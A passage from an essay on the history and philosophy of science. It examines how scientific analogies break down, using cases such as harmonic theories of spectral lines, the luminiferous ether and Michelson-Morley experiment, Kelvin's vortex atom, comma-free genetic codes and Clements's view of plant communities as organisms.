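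Spectral lines come from changes in an atom's energy, not from overtones. An atom can exist only in certain states, each with its own energy. When it drops from one state to a lower one, it gives off a photon, a unit of light, whose energy is the difference between the two, as teaching notes from the University of Toronto explain. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency, so every frequency in the table is a difference between two terms, 1/4 for the lower state and 1/n² for the upper one. The difference between two simple fractions is also a fairly simple fraction, which is why the first few lines stand in small whole-number ratios. Stoney calculated correctly and the pattern he found was real, but it didn't come from a fundamental vibration.

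### Whether the search was worth it

A defender of the acoustic analogy could reply that it was useful. Rydberg, who later extended Balmer's law to other elements, wrote that Stoney deserved part of the credit for its discovery, since Balmer's achievement was to fit the fourth line in with the other three. According to *Tuning the Atoms*, Balmer himself explained the formula in terms of overtones from which one could work out a fundamental tone, though he left this explanation out of his later writings.

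I think it is fair to grant the defender the expectation of order.

Balmer would probably have had good wavelength measurements for hydrogen even if nobody had compared spectral lines to the overtones of a string. Rydberg complained that people had put immense labor into measuring wavelengths because chemists and astronomers needed them, and had looked only in passing at how the numbers were related.

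The analogy did lead Hartley to plot spectra by frequency, which was useful. Most maps showed wavelength, but harmonic relations are easier to study by frequency. Zinc has three groups of three lines, which begin at 2,079, 2,989 and 3,571 waves per millimeter. The second line lies 39, 39 and 38 waves above the first, and the third lies another 18, 18 and 20 above the second. Harmonics could not explain this pattern, because two notes a fixed musical interval apart have a constant ratio of frequencies, while here the ratio changes from group to group and the difference stays the same, within the accuracy of the measurements. Rydberg considered this observation very important, and it fits the later explanation, in which frequencies correspond to differences between energies.

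So finding that the ratios matched no better than chance gave physicists good reason to stop collecting them, but little reason to stop looking for a law. Many seem to have stopped both. Landauer says the subject attracted little attention for several years, until Balmer's formula appeared.

The result also did not rule out the broader picture of a vibrating atom, since an atom might ring like a bell. Schuster still called the slowest vibration in a series the "fundamental" in 1896. Lindemann wrote in *Zur Theorie der Spectrallinien* (1901) that physicists generally explained spectral lines, by analogy with sound, as the molecules' own vibrations, but had not settled what was vibrating. That picture lasted until quantum theory, more than thirty years after Schuster's test.

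### Comparing hits with chance

In this case, the sign that the analogy has broken down is that its predictions succeed no more often than they would if it were false. Researchers can test for this by defining a hit, counting the hits, and comparing that count with an estimate of how many the same data would yield if the analogy were false. The definition has to come first, because anyone who sets the largest allowed number after seeing the data can get almost any score. In the table for 50 lines, raising that limit from 10 to 99 increases the expected matches from 4 to 368.

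If the overtone analogy predicts spectral lines no better than chance, its hits are no evidence for it. A better result, such as hydrogen's, means only that there is some order in the data, which may have a quite different source.

Often nobody can compare an analogy's predictions with chance, because doing so requires many predictions of the same kind and some idea of how they would turn out by luck. Carnot took one theorem and a few questions from the theory of caloric, and there is no population of random heat engines to compare them with. Physicists also can't test the nuclear mass formula this way on the masses they fitted it to. Even for spectra, the estimate of how many matches would occur by chance is rough, because real lines crowd together toward the end of a series instead of scattering evenly. If researchers publish only their matches, the number of matches can't show whether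 the analogy predicts better than chance.

New data can sometimes show that a rule fits no better than chance. Rydberg describes a rule devised by Baron Nordenskiöld, in which the logarithms of an element's wavelengths differ by whole multiples of a fixed step. The rule agreed very well with the lines then known, but when Rydberg added lines measured since, the step generally had to shrink to about twice the permissible error. With a step that small, any line would fall within the permissible error of a value the rule allows.

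Lecoq had a more impressive success with a rule connecting wavelengths with atomic weights, which gave good values for the newly discovered elements gallium and germanium. The rule depended on a constant that should have been the same for every family of elements. Rydberg calculated it as +29.76 for the family of aluminum, gallium and indium, but −12.22 for the preceding family of magnesium, zinc and cadmium.

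## Repairs that bring no new predictions: the light-carrying ether and the vortex atom

Lecoq could have kept that rule by giving each family of elements its own constant. The rule would then have fitted every known family, but nobody could have used it to predict a family whose constant was unknown. A repair changes an analogy so that it survives a contrary result. It is a warning sign when it explains that result and predicts nothing else. One such repair proves little, but if every contrary result leads to another, the analogy has probably stopped guiding research, because experimenters find the answers and theorists adjust the analogy afterward.

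Heisenberg's rebuilding of the liquid drop from protons and neutrons was a better kind of repair, because the new version later gave the energy of fission as well as the masses it was meant to explain. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programs by whether they produced new predictions like this. According to Kragh's summary in *The Vortex Atom* (2002), a program is progressive if it predicts new facts and experiments confirm some of them, and degenerating if it goes a long time without such a success.

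### A medium for light

In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel persuaded physicists that light is a wave, partly by showing that two beams can cancel each other. Every other wave physicists knew traveled through a medium, as sound travels through air, so they supposed that light did too. They called this medium the luminiferous (light-carrying) ether and thought it filled all of space.

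The comparison with sound carried over a definite causal relation between a medium and its waves. The stiffness and density of air determine how fast sound moves through it, and someone moving through the air meets sound waves at a different speed than someone standing still. If light is like sound, physicists should be able to work out the ether's stiffness from the behavior of light and detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

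Much of the great success of wave optics required only that light be a wave, without any particular medium. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson deduced from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its center. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. The calculation adds up waves that arrive in step, and its result is the same whatever is vibrating.

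The ether did lead Fresnel to a correct prediction. Arago had found that the Earth's motion makes no difference to how a prism bends starlight. To explain this, Fresnel proposed in 1818 that a moving transparent body carries light along at a fraction of its own speed, 1 − 1/n², where n is the factor by which the body slows light. For water n is about 1.33, so light in a stream should gain about 44 percent of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this in 1851 by sending light through flowing water. After repeating the experiment and getting a result that agreed, Michelson and Morley wrote in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther* (1887) that the partial drag "must be considered as fully proved". Partial drag also explained why filling a telescope with water doesn't change the slight tilt astronomers use to allow for the Earth's motion, although simple reasoning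 implied that the tilt would have to be one third larger.

Fresnel's repair brought new predictions, but attempts to work out what the ether was made of did less well. In a sound wave, air moves back and forth along the direction of travel, but experiments with polarized light showed that light vibrates sideways. Air and water can't carry sideways waves through their interior because, unlike solids, they don't spring back when one layer slides over another. The speed of a sideways wave in a solid is the square root of the ratio of its rigidity to its density, which gives about 3.2 kilometers per second for steel. To carry light at 300,000 kilometers per second, the ether would need a ratio about nine billion times that of steel, yet the planets moved through this solid without measurably slowing down.

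In the 1840s the physicist George Gabriel Stokes suggested that the ether might behave like pitch or jelly, which spring back from a quick disturbance but give way to a slow one. It could then spring back from light, which vibrates hundreds of trillions of times a second, and give way to a planet, which is very slow by comparison. A solid should also carry compression waves, but nobody could detect any in reflected or refracted light. James MacCullagh had dealt with that difficulty in 1839 by designing an ether that resisted only rotation (Silliman, 1963, *William Thomson*). These repairs made the ether consistent with existing optical results but gave experimenters little new to look for.

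Few physicists concluded that there was no ether. Kragh (2014), in *A Sense of Crisis*, reports that they argued about its nature but hardly ever about its existence. Late in the century they largely gave up mechanical ethers for one that obeyed James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, and this made the ether more important to them. The German theorist August Föppl compared space without ether to a forest without trees.

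### The shift that Michelson and Morley expected

Fresnel had assumed that the ether outside transparent bodies is at rest. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so an ether wind should blow through every laboratory. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure it by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves out and back along perpendicular paths, and recombining them. The recombined light forms bright bands, called fringes, where the waves are in step and dark bands where they are out of step. If one path lengthens by a whole wavelength relative to the other, the pattern moves by one fringe.

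Let D be the length of each path, v the Earth's speed and c the speed of light. Along the direction of the Earth's motion, light gains on the far mirror at a speed of c − v and meets the returning apparatus at c + v. The round trip takes D/(c − v) + D/(c + v), and in that time light travels

2D ÷ (1 − v²/c²), or very nearly 2D(1 + v²/c²).

On the other path the mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way, so the light follows the two slanting sides of a triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem their total length is

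2D ÷ √(1 − v²/c²), or very nearly 2D(1 + v²/2c²).

The first path is longer by D × v²/c². Rotating the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the two paths, so the difference changes by twice that amount. The Earth's speed is one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is one part in 100 million. With D equal to 11 meters, the change is 2 × 11 ÷ 100,000,000 meters, or 220 nanometers. The wavelength of the yellow light was about 550 nanometers, so the fringes should have moved by 220/550, or 0.4 of a fringe.

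Michelson had tried the experiment alone in 1881 but had overlooked the lengthening of the sideways path. In 1886 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz pointed out that the expected effect was therefore only half as large as Michelson had thought, and too close to the experimental error to settle anything. For the new attempt, Michelson and Morley used repeated reflections to make the light's path about ten times as long. They mounted the mirrors on a block of stone floating in mercury, kept it turning once every six minutes, and read the position of the fringes at sixteen points on each turn. They did this at about noon and six in the evening on several days in July 1887.

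The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected value and probably less than a fortieth, or 0.01 of a fringe. Since the shift depends on the square of the speed, any ether wind was probably slower than a sixth of the Earth's orbital speed, or 5 kilometers per second. According to a table in *The Michelson-Morley Experiment*, a 1927 repetition put the limit at 0.6 percent of the expected shift.

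Michelson and Morley concluded that Fresnel's stationary ether was refuted, and looked for another kind. If the Earth dragged the nearby ether along, the ether wind might reappear at some height, so they suggested repeating the experiment on an isolated mountain peak. This repair would at least have made a new prediction. Stokes had worked out a theory of this sort, but Lorentz had shown that its assumptions about the ether's motion contradicted each other.

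### From contraction to relativity

In 1889 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald proposed that motion through the ether affects the forces between molecules, so that bodies change in size. Lorentz reached the same idea independently in 1892. If everything shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), the two light paths become equal. An 11-meter length would shrink by only 55 nanometers, and nobody could check this with a ruler because the ruler would shrink too.

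FitzGerald and Lorentz had a physical reason for the idea. Maxwell's equations imply that motion alters electric and magnetic forces in the required way, and the molecular forces that hold a stone together might well behave similarly. But according to MathPages, Lorentz admitted he had no real justification for extending the rule to molecular forces, except that it accounted for Michelson's result.

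More contrary results followed. A transparent body squeezed along one direction normally splits light into two beams, so a body squeezed by the ether wind might do the same. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 found no such effect. In 1903 Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble looked for a slight twist that the ether wind should give to a charged capacitor, and found none. Physicists were aware of the warning sign at the time. Lorentz conceded in 1904 that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial, as Henri Poincaré had already complained.

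Lorentz's answer was a general theory in which no experiment on light could reveal uniform motion through the ether. Its core was a set of equations relating positions and times in the ether (x and t) to those in a laboratory moving along the x direction at speed v:

x′ = (x − vt) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

Lorentz took t to be the true time and t′ to be a mathematical aid.

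In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same for every observer in uniform motion and that light in empty space always has the same speed, however its source moves. In his theory t′ is simply the time that clocks in the moving laboratory show, and no ether is needed. Martinez (2007), in *Publications in the History of Science and Math*, contrasts the two explanations of contraction. FitzGerald thought that objects physically shrink as they push through the ether, while Einstein held that length depends on the observer's motion.

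### Correct equations from a misleading analogy

Lorentz's ether theory is a hard case for the warning sign, because physicists still use its equations, now called the Lorentz transformations. Someone who dismissed the whole theory in 1904 as a series of ad hoc repairs would have discarded these equations too. The theory also predicted that an electron becomes harder to deflect as it goes faster, by a factor of about 2.3 at 90 percent of the speed of light, and experiments eventually confirmed this new prediction.

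But these predictions came from the equations, and the ether added nothing to them. The comparison with sound had implied that a medium fixes the speed of light waves, so that an observer can detect motion through it. Each of Lorentz's repairs removed a way of detecting that motion, and by 1904 none remained. The only reason left to think light needed a medium was that sound needs one. If physicists had asked which part of the theory produced the predictions, the warning sign would have led them to doubt the ether and keep the transformations.

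They would still have needed a reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Lorentz's, since both gave the same results for the experiments of the day. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002) offers a common-cause argument. In Lorentz's theory, every force in nature has to follow the same transformations, but nothing explains why. In Einstein's, they all do because the transformations describe space and time themselves. When physicists later found a new force holding nuclei together, a follower of Einstein could expect it to obey the transformations, while a follower of Lorentz would have had to assume this again.

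A repair can make a successful new prediction even when the analogy behind it is wrong. Fresnel's drag predicted Fizeau's result more than thirty years in advance, but the ether doesn't exist. In 1907 Max von Laue derived Fresnel's fraction from Einstein's rule for combining speeds, without assuming an ether. A successful prediction is evidence only for the assumptions needed to make it, which may be a small part of the analogy.

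### Atoms as rings in a perfect fluid

While Maxwell and others worked on the ether as a carrier of light, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were made of a fluid of the same general kind. He drew on work on whirling motion that Hermann von Helmholtz had published in 1858. Helmholtz proved three theorems about a perfect fluid, one without friction. First, the strength of a vortex, meaning its cross section multiplied by its rate of rotation, never changes, so a vortex stretched to half its cross-sectional area spins twice as fast. Second, the fluid in a vortex always remains part of it, and the vortex must either close on itself in a ring or extend to the edge of the fluid. Third, fluid that isn't rotating never begins to rotate.

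In January 1867 Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait demonstrated something similar in an Edinburgh lecture room, using smoke rings from two boxes. According to Silliman, when one ring followed another, the leading ring widened and slowed while the one behind narrowed, sped up and passed through it, and then they changed places. Rings that met at an angle glanced off each other and quivered violently. Tait could not cut the rings with a knife, because they moved aside or wriggled around the blade.

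A month later Kelvin told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that such rings, in a perfect fluid filling all space, were "the only true atoms". He disliked the usual picture of atoms as hard elastic pellets because it explained the elasticity of gases by assuming that atoms are elastic. The vortex ring seemed to require no such assumption. It would last forever, as Helmholtz had proved, and bounce, as Tait's rings did. Rings could also be knotted or linked in endless ways, so each chemical element could have its own kind. Their vibrations might explain spectral lines. Sodium's yellow light consists of two lines close together, so Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom might be two rings joined like links in a chain.

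Maxwell admired the vortex atom theory because nobody could adjust it to fit the facts. In an 1875 encyclopedia article, quoted in *The Vortex Atom*, he pointed out that believers in other atoms could invent a new force whenever they met a new phenomenon, but Kelvin's followers could not. Once a vortex atom was moving, the laws of the fluid determined everything it did, although the mathematics would be enormously difficult.

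### Adding more kinds of vortex

J. J. Thomson (no relation to Kelvin) made the most serious attempt to obtain testable results, published in 1883. He calculated how vortices move when they are evenly spaced around a circle and found that up to six can form a stable group but seven can't. If each vortex accounts for one chemical bond, no atom in a gas should hold more than six others. This agreed with what chemists knew, since the most they had found was six, in tungsten chloride. But the same scheme gave nitrogen and phosphorus only one bond each, which was plainly wrong.

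Thomson's theory of gases also predicted that molecules move more slowly when a gas is heated, because a vortex ring grows and slows down as it gains energy. In the ordinary theory they move faster. Osborne Reynolds, an authority on fluids, saw that the speed of sound could decide between the theories, because sound can't travel through a gas faster than the molecules that carry it. If Thomson's theory were right, sound should slow down as a gas gets hotter. In fact its speed rises with the square root of the absolute temperature, from about 331 meters per second in air at the freezing point of water to about 387 at the boiling point.

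Maxwell had found another difficulty in 1877. A vortex can vibrate in infinitely many ways, which made it attractive for explaining spectra but unworkable for explaining gases. By the accepted rule for sharing energy, those vibrations would soon absorb all the energy of a gas, and heating it by one degree would then take an infinite amount of heat. Thomson replied that the rule was wrong.

Other physicists kept the theory going by changing the vortex. William Hicks, a mathematical physicist in Sheffield, introduced rings with hollow cores and rings with cores of varying density. FitzGerald reviewed the theory's difficulties in 1896 and suggested ways around them. The table lists some of these repairs, as Kragh describes them, and what else each one implied.

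| Difficulty | Repair | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Matter is far denser than the ether | Vortices have cores denser than the fluid around them (Hicks) | None |
| Vortex rings have no reason to attract one another as masses do | Hollow vortices pulsate and so attract (Hicks) | A "negative" matter that repels ordinary matter; nobody found any |
| Sound travels faster in hot gas | Atoms are thick rings or spheres, or the surrounding ether is more complicated (FitzGerald) | None |
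| A mercury atom should have 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom | Heavy rings have thick, slowly turning cores (FitzGerald) | None |
| Heating a body should increase its inertia, which would upset the planets' orbits | Heating increases its weight in the same proportion (FitzGerald) | Hot bodies weigh more; nobody had measured this reliably |

Two of the five repairs implied something new, but neither led to a confirmed result. The other three explained only the difficulty they were meant to fix. They also took away the quality that Maxwell had praised in the theory. Hicks admitted that a dense core added a second kind of basic matter and so lost some of the original simplicity.

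Kragh argues that the vortex theory "explained too much – and therefore too little". With enough kinds of vortex, a theorist could account for the atomic weight of chlorine, but could have accounted for any other value equally well. Hicks's hollow vortices could reproduce almost any feature of a spectrum. FitzGerald found this flexibility encouraging. He said in 1888 that, with innumerable motions possible in a fluid, it seemed almost impossible that none of them would explain the universe.

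Hicks defended the theory to the British Association in 1895 by arguing that its mathematics was still too undeveloped for anyone to test it, so its failures proved little. That would have been a good defense in 1875, when the theory had one kind of fluid and its consequences were fixed even if nobody could calculate them. It was weaker by 1895, because better mathematics could show how a hollow, spherical or dense-cored vortex would behave, but not which kind an atom was.

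### The ring that would not last

Kelvin's original ring had a more basic problem. For years he tried to prove that it was stable, meaning that a small disturbance would die away or make the ring vibrate, but would not grow. Around 1887 he concluded that the ring was unstable and that a disturbed ring must eventually dissipate. This is consistent with Helmholtz's theorems, which guarantee that rotating fluid keeps rotating, but not that it stays together in a ring. The rotating fluid can spread out and mix ever more finely with the fluid around it until no atom is left.

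Molinari (2026), in *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization*, builds a general account of failed analogies on this case. Every analogy between physical systems relies on simplifications, or idealizations, that make the two systems look alike. Scientists test an analogy by relaxing some of these idealizations. If the feature that the analogy was meant to explain disappears, the analogy has failed. Kelvin wanted to explain why atoms last, so the test was whether a slightly less ideal ring would also last.

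The calculation shows how much depended on the idealization. Suppose the ring has radius R and strength Γ, its core has a very small radius a, and a disturbance bends it into n waves around its circumference. In the simplest approximation, the disturbance grows at the rate

(Γ ÷ 4πR²) × n√(1 − n²) × ln(a/R).

For two or more waves, 1 − n² is negative, so its square root is imaginary. An imaginary growth rate here means that the ring vibrates and the disturbance doesn't grow. The ring therefore appears stable in this approximation, which keeps only the part that dominates when the core is extremely thin. Sheila Widnall and J. P. Sullivan included the next part in 1973 and found the ring "almost always unstable", even with a small core and in a fluid without friction.

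Carnot's ideal engine is a useful guide to real engines because small departures from the ideal have small effects. An engine with a little friction does slightly less work than the ideal one, and an engine with more friction does less still. The ideal vortex ring is not a useful guide in this way. It would last forever if undisturbed, but even a slight disturbance grows until the ring is gone.

Molinari's account is more useful as a warning than the date of the proof might suggest. Kelvin had no proof of instability in the 1880s, but he knew that many years of trying to prove stability, which the theory needed most, had failed. However, the account covers less than Kragh's, because people could see that vortex rings don't attract each other as masses do, and that sound travels faster in hot air, without relaxing any idealization. Kragh also holds that experiment never clearly refuted the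 vortex atom, while Molinari calls the instability a decisive setback. Both can be right, since the instability ruled out Kelvin's ring but didn't stop people from trying other kinds of vortex.

### Why physicists kept the vortex atom

Some of the founders of the vortex atom theory abandoned it early. In December 1883 Tait told Kelvin that he would "smash Vortex-atoms" at a meeting the following month. By about 1890 J. J. Thomson had stopped treating the theory as realistic. But Hicks was still publishing new versions in 1898, and Michelson wrote in 1903 that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not".

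In letters from the late 1890s, Kelvin and J. J. Thomson drew different conclusions from the vortex atom's record. Silas Holman, a retired professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had asked for their opinions. Kelvin replied that the theory had not helped with crystals, electricity, chemistry or gravitation, and that he was giving it up with great regret. Thomson knew of nothing "manifestly incapable of being explained by it" and still regarded it as the goal to aim at. His standard was much too easy to meet, because after so many repairs hardly anything could have been clearly impossible for the theory to explain.

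Physicists had no good alternative to the vortex atom until the discovery of the electron in 1897. Molinari and Silliman both give this as a reason the theory survived, and it is the most respectable reason, since a poor theory of atoms may be better to work with than none. Silliman adds Kelvin's reputation, the appeal of a simple hypothesis, and the difficulty of deriving anything that experimenters could check. Kragh points to the training of the more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, mostly from Cambridge, who worked on vortices. The problems suited their skills and offered them careers. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations, and this did not discourage him. Hardly anyone outside Britain and the United States took the theory up, and Helmholtz himself ignored it. If the evidence alone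 had kept the theory alive, more physicists in Germany and France should have accepted it, since they could read the same papers.

The years of calculation produced results that outlasted the vortex atom. Kelvin combined Helmholtz's results into a single theorem, that the circulation around a loop of fluid (roughly, how much the fluid turns along the loop) never changes if there is no friction. The theorem is still in textbooks, and Silliman credits the vortex theorists with helping to shape modern hydrodynamics and aerodynamics. J. J. Thomson also applied the method to a different kind of atom, one made of electrons. Kragh (2010), in *Before Bohr*, traces that idea to work on the stability of vortices on a circle, and Thomson's detailed model of 1904 used modified versions of the 1883 calculations.

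Tait began to classify knots in 1876 because he hoped to match them to the elements and their spectra. He soon faced the awkward question of why there are so few elements when there are so many simple knots. He never found the match, but his classification became a foundation of mathematical knot theory. His later papers on knots, from 1884 and 1885, don't mention vortex atoms.

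## Evidence that the analogy itself shapes: the genetic code and plant communities

Osborne Reynolds could use the speed of sound as evidence against the vortex atom because measuring it required no theory of vortices. Such direct evidence, which comes from observing the target without assuming the analogy, is not always available. An analogy can influence which observations researchers make, and the results may then agree with it whether or not it is true. In the 1950s, the comparison of heredity with a written code led biologists to several wrong schemes, but biochemists could soon test them in tubes of bacterial extract. The comparison of a plant community with an organism lasted much longer, partly because it affected where botanists put their sample plots.

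### Four letters and twenty amino acids

A protein is a chain built from about 20 kinds of amino acid, while DNA is a chain built from only four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in 1953, the physicist George Gamow asked how the sequence of bases could determine the sequence of amino acids. *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) quotes a letter in which Gamow compares DNA to a long number written with four digits and a protein to a long word in a 20-letter alphabet. Theorists could then treat heredity as a translation problem and work on it before anyone knew the chemistry.

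Gamow's first answer, published in 1954, was that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes in the double helix. Each hole has one base at the top, one at the bottom and a pair of bases across the middle. A pairs only with T, and C only with G, so there are two kinds of pair. If the hole's orientation doesn't matter, the top and bottom bases can form 10 combinations, four with the same base twice and six with different bases. Combined with the two kinds of pair, these make 20 kinds of hole.

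In this scheme neighboring amino acids share bases, which limits the orders in which they can occur. Crick wrote in *On Protein Synthesis* (1958) that the known sequence of insulin was enough to refute it. In 1957 Sydney Brenner ruled out every overlapping code based on triplets, or groups of three bases. In such a code, the last two bases of one triplet are the first two of the next, so only four triplets can follow any given one. An amino acid that has nine different neighbors on one side must therefore have at least three triplets. Brenner added up these minimums for all the amino acids and got more than the 64 possible triplets.

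If the words do not overlap, two letters are too few, because they make only 16 combinations. Three letters make 64, which raised the question of why there are only 20 amino acids. Theorists also had to explain how a cell finds where each word begins, since nothing in the chain marks the boundaries. In 1957, Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel published a single rule that answered both questions. Reading from the wrong starting point must never produce a valid word. In an English example from *Genetic Coding* (Golomb, 1962), if BAT and END are words, ATE and TEN can't be, because both appear in BATEND.

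The rule allows at most 20 words. Of the 64 triplets, it excludes the four that repeat one letter, because if AAA were a word, AAAAAA would contain it in the wrong positions as well as the right ones. The other 60 triplets fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, where moving the first letter of one triplet to the end gives another. Writing ACG twice gives ACGACG, which also contains CGA and GAC, so only one triplet from each group can be a word.

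In *Comma-less Codes*, an earlier note on the idea, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) also showed that a code can reach this maximum. In one such code, the letters are ordered A, C, G, T, and a triplet is a word only if its second letter comes later in that order than its first and its third comes no later than its second. Two such triplets have C in the middle, six have G and 12 have T, for a total of 20. A triplet read one letter late begins with a word's second and third letters, which never rise in the order, so it cannot be a word. A triplet read two letters late ends with the first and second letters of the next word, which always rise, so it cannot be a word either.

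### Several ways to reach twenty

The result was attractive because it explained a number biologists already knew. In Goldstein (2018), *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, Brenner recalls that 20 became "the magic number" and that people assumed any scheme that produced it had to have some truth to it. But by 1957 at least three schemes had produced 20.

| Scheme | Rule | How it gives 20 |
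|---|---|---|
| Diamond code (Gamow, 1954) | Each kind of hole in the helix holds one amino acid | 10 combinations of top and bottom bases × 2 kinds of pair |
| Combination code (Gamow and Yčas, 1955) | The order of letters within a triplet doesn't matter | 4 with one letter, 12 with two, 4 with three |
| Comma-free code (Crick, Griffith and Orgel, 1957) | Reading from the wrong place never gives a word | (64 − 4) ÷ 3 |

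At most one of these could be right, so at least two of the matches were coincidences. Golomb, a mathematician who worked on the problem, wrote that it was "all too easy" to get from 64 words to 20 classes by adding almost any arbitrary constraint. Stegmann lists more than a dozen schemes that scientists called codes between 1953 and 1958. Because theorists tried so many schemes and favored those that gave 20, a match was weak evidence, as simple ratios among iron's 1,200 spectral lines had been.

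Crick seems to have known how weak the case for the comma-free code was. In 1958 he wrote that he could not tell whether it was "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter". The 1956 note also mentioned finding the words by starting at one end of the chain and counting off in threes, but set this possibility aside because there was no evidence for or against it. It later proved to be correct.

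### A message with one letter

Two biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, who were studying how cells make proteins, ran the experiment that ended the comma-free code. In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) describe grinding up bacteria and keeping the parts that build proteins. They added RNA and radioactive amino acids to this extract, separated out any new protein and measured its radioactivity. If the RNA coded for a particular amino acid, the protein would contain more of it.

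One of their RNAs was artificial and consisted entirely of U. On May 27, 1961, Matthaei put it into 20 tubes, each with a different labeled amino acid, according to Sharrer in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*. The tube with labeled phenylalanine gave a strong signal. In the published figures, radioactivity from phenylalanine rose from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram of protein, about a 900-fold increase. RNA made only of A gave 50, and RNA made only of C gave 38. The U message had little effect on 17 other amino acids they tested.

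In a triplet code, a message made only of U has one possible word, UUU, which the comma-free code forbids. Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know how many letters a word has, but a comma-free code would also forbid UU and UUUU. A one-letter code would have avoided the problem but could specify only four amino acids.

Evidence from natural DNA also counted against the comma-free code. Golomb and Lloyd Welch had shown that in any 20-word comma-free code, no letter can occur more than three times in a row, and biologists soon found runs of four and five in natural DNA. A defender of the code could no longer convincingly object that an artificial message in a test tube might not behave like a natural one in a living cell.

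Crick's own laboratory also supplied evidence. *On the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1963) describes experiments on a virus that infects bacteria, using mutations that seemed to add a single base to a gene. One or two additions made the gene useless, but three could restore some of its activity. Four or five did not work, and six did. A sentence made of three-letter words behaves similarly. Adding one letter to SEE THE DOG RUN gives SEE XTH EDO GRU N, in which every word after the first is wrong. With three added letters it can become SEE XTX HEX DOG RUN, which is damaged in the middle but correct at the end. The results are what one would expect if the cell reads bases in threes from a fixed starting point, and a cell that does this doesn't need a code that excludes false words.

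### What remained of the code

Biologists eventually established that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and the other three mark the end of a chain. Phenylalanine has two triplets, UUU and UUC, and some amino acids have six. The comma-free scheme had predicted 20 meaningful triplets and 44 meaningless ones.

Theorists wrongly expected an economical design, in which 64 possible words would be too many for 20 meanings unless some rule explained the surplus. They knew that several words might stand for one amino acid, since Crick had considered such codes as early as 1955 and Gamow's diamond code was already one. Searls (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, suggests that Gamow disliked the amount of redundancy that triplets implied and designed his schemes partly to remove it.

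Biologists kept the broader comparison with a code. The order of bases determines the order of amino acids, triplet by triplet, and biologists can look up what each triplet stands for. Some historians and philosophers still consider the word "code" misleading. Stegmann defends it, arguing that scientists in the 1950s used it to refer to definite, though incomplete, hypotheses about how a cell puts amino acids in order. Scientists could refute one of these hypotheses without giving up the comparison.

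Crick concluded that if the code had a logical basis, biologists could reasonably combine good and bad data and guess the rest from the pattern, but if the assignment of triplets was largely a historical accident, they would have to prove each assignment separately. Hayes, in *Ode to the Code*, notes that some organisms use slightly different codes, so natural selection may have improved the assignments over time. The code may therefore be well adapted in some respects even though it is not economical in the way theorists expected.

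In a 1993 interview, Web of Stories' *How we came to write the genetic code*, Crick said that nobody could have solved the problem by abstract reasoning and called the effort "partly a waste of time but not totally so". One benefit was that it raised a question experimenters could answer. In another Web of Stories interview, Brenner recalls that the comma-free code led the group to ask how many triplets are nonsense. The virus experiments suggested that few are, which was further evidence against the comma-free code.

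The biochemists also briefly made a mistake about which triplets code for amino acids. Golomb's April 1962 table of early results lists only triplets that contain U, and Crick reports that people at first wondered whether every triplet had to include it. Most of the early RNA mixtures contained U, so the pattern was partly due to what experimenters had chosen to test. Golomb recommended trying the 27 triplets without U, and by December Crick could report that RNA made of C and A also worked. The mistake was easy to correct because anyone could make a different mixture, and an experimenter's beliefs about codes don't affect the reading on a radiation counter.

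### The plant community as an organism

Plant ecologists faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *Plant Succession* (1916), the American botanist Frederic Clements compared a region's mature vegetation, such as a prairie or a spruce forest, to an adult organism. He held that a plant formation "arises, grows, matures, and dies". In his account, vegetation on bare ground develops through a regular series of stages, called succession, until it reaches a stable climax that depends mainly on the climate. After a fire, the vegetation repeats the later stages, and he compared this to reproduction.

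This gave ecologists a way to connect observations that had seemed unrelated. Lichens on a rock, reeds in a pond and shrubs in an abandoned field could all be early stages of the same kind of forest. The analogy also suggested that early plants cause the change by building up soil and casting shade, which makes the place more suitable for the plants that replace them. In 1919 the range scientist Arthur Sampson applied the stages of succession to a practical problem, judging whether livestock had overgrazed a pasture. He took the return of plants typical of an early stage as a sign that the land was deteriorating.

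The parts of an animal depend on one another, develop together and are bounded by the same skin. If a plant community is like an animal in this respect, its species should tend to occur together and stop growing at about the same place. Someone walking from one community to another should see many species replaced by others within a short distance.

Henry Gleason, another American botanist, denied this in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926). In Gleason's view, what grows in a place depends on which seeds happen to arrive and which plants can survive there. Each species has its own means of spreading and its own needs, so each is "a law unto itself". Conditions such as moisture and temperature usually change gradually, and the mixture of species changes with them. The northern and southern floodplain forests along the Mississippi, one of Gleason's examples, are plainly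 different, but there is no point between them where one ends and the other begins.

Clements and his followers could explain intermediate vegetation as a transition zone between two communities, or as a community that had not yet matured or that fire or grazing had held back. Clements had separate names for several of these cases. Some of these explanations were surely correct in particular places, but together they made it hard for any single stretch of mixed forest to count against the theory.

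### Typical stands

Ecologists usually described a community by sampling stands, which are patches of fairly uniform vegetation. Many chose stands that looked typical and avoided transitions, much as an anatomist would choose healthy adult specimens. This makes sense if communities are distinct, but it makes them look distinct even if they are not.

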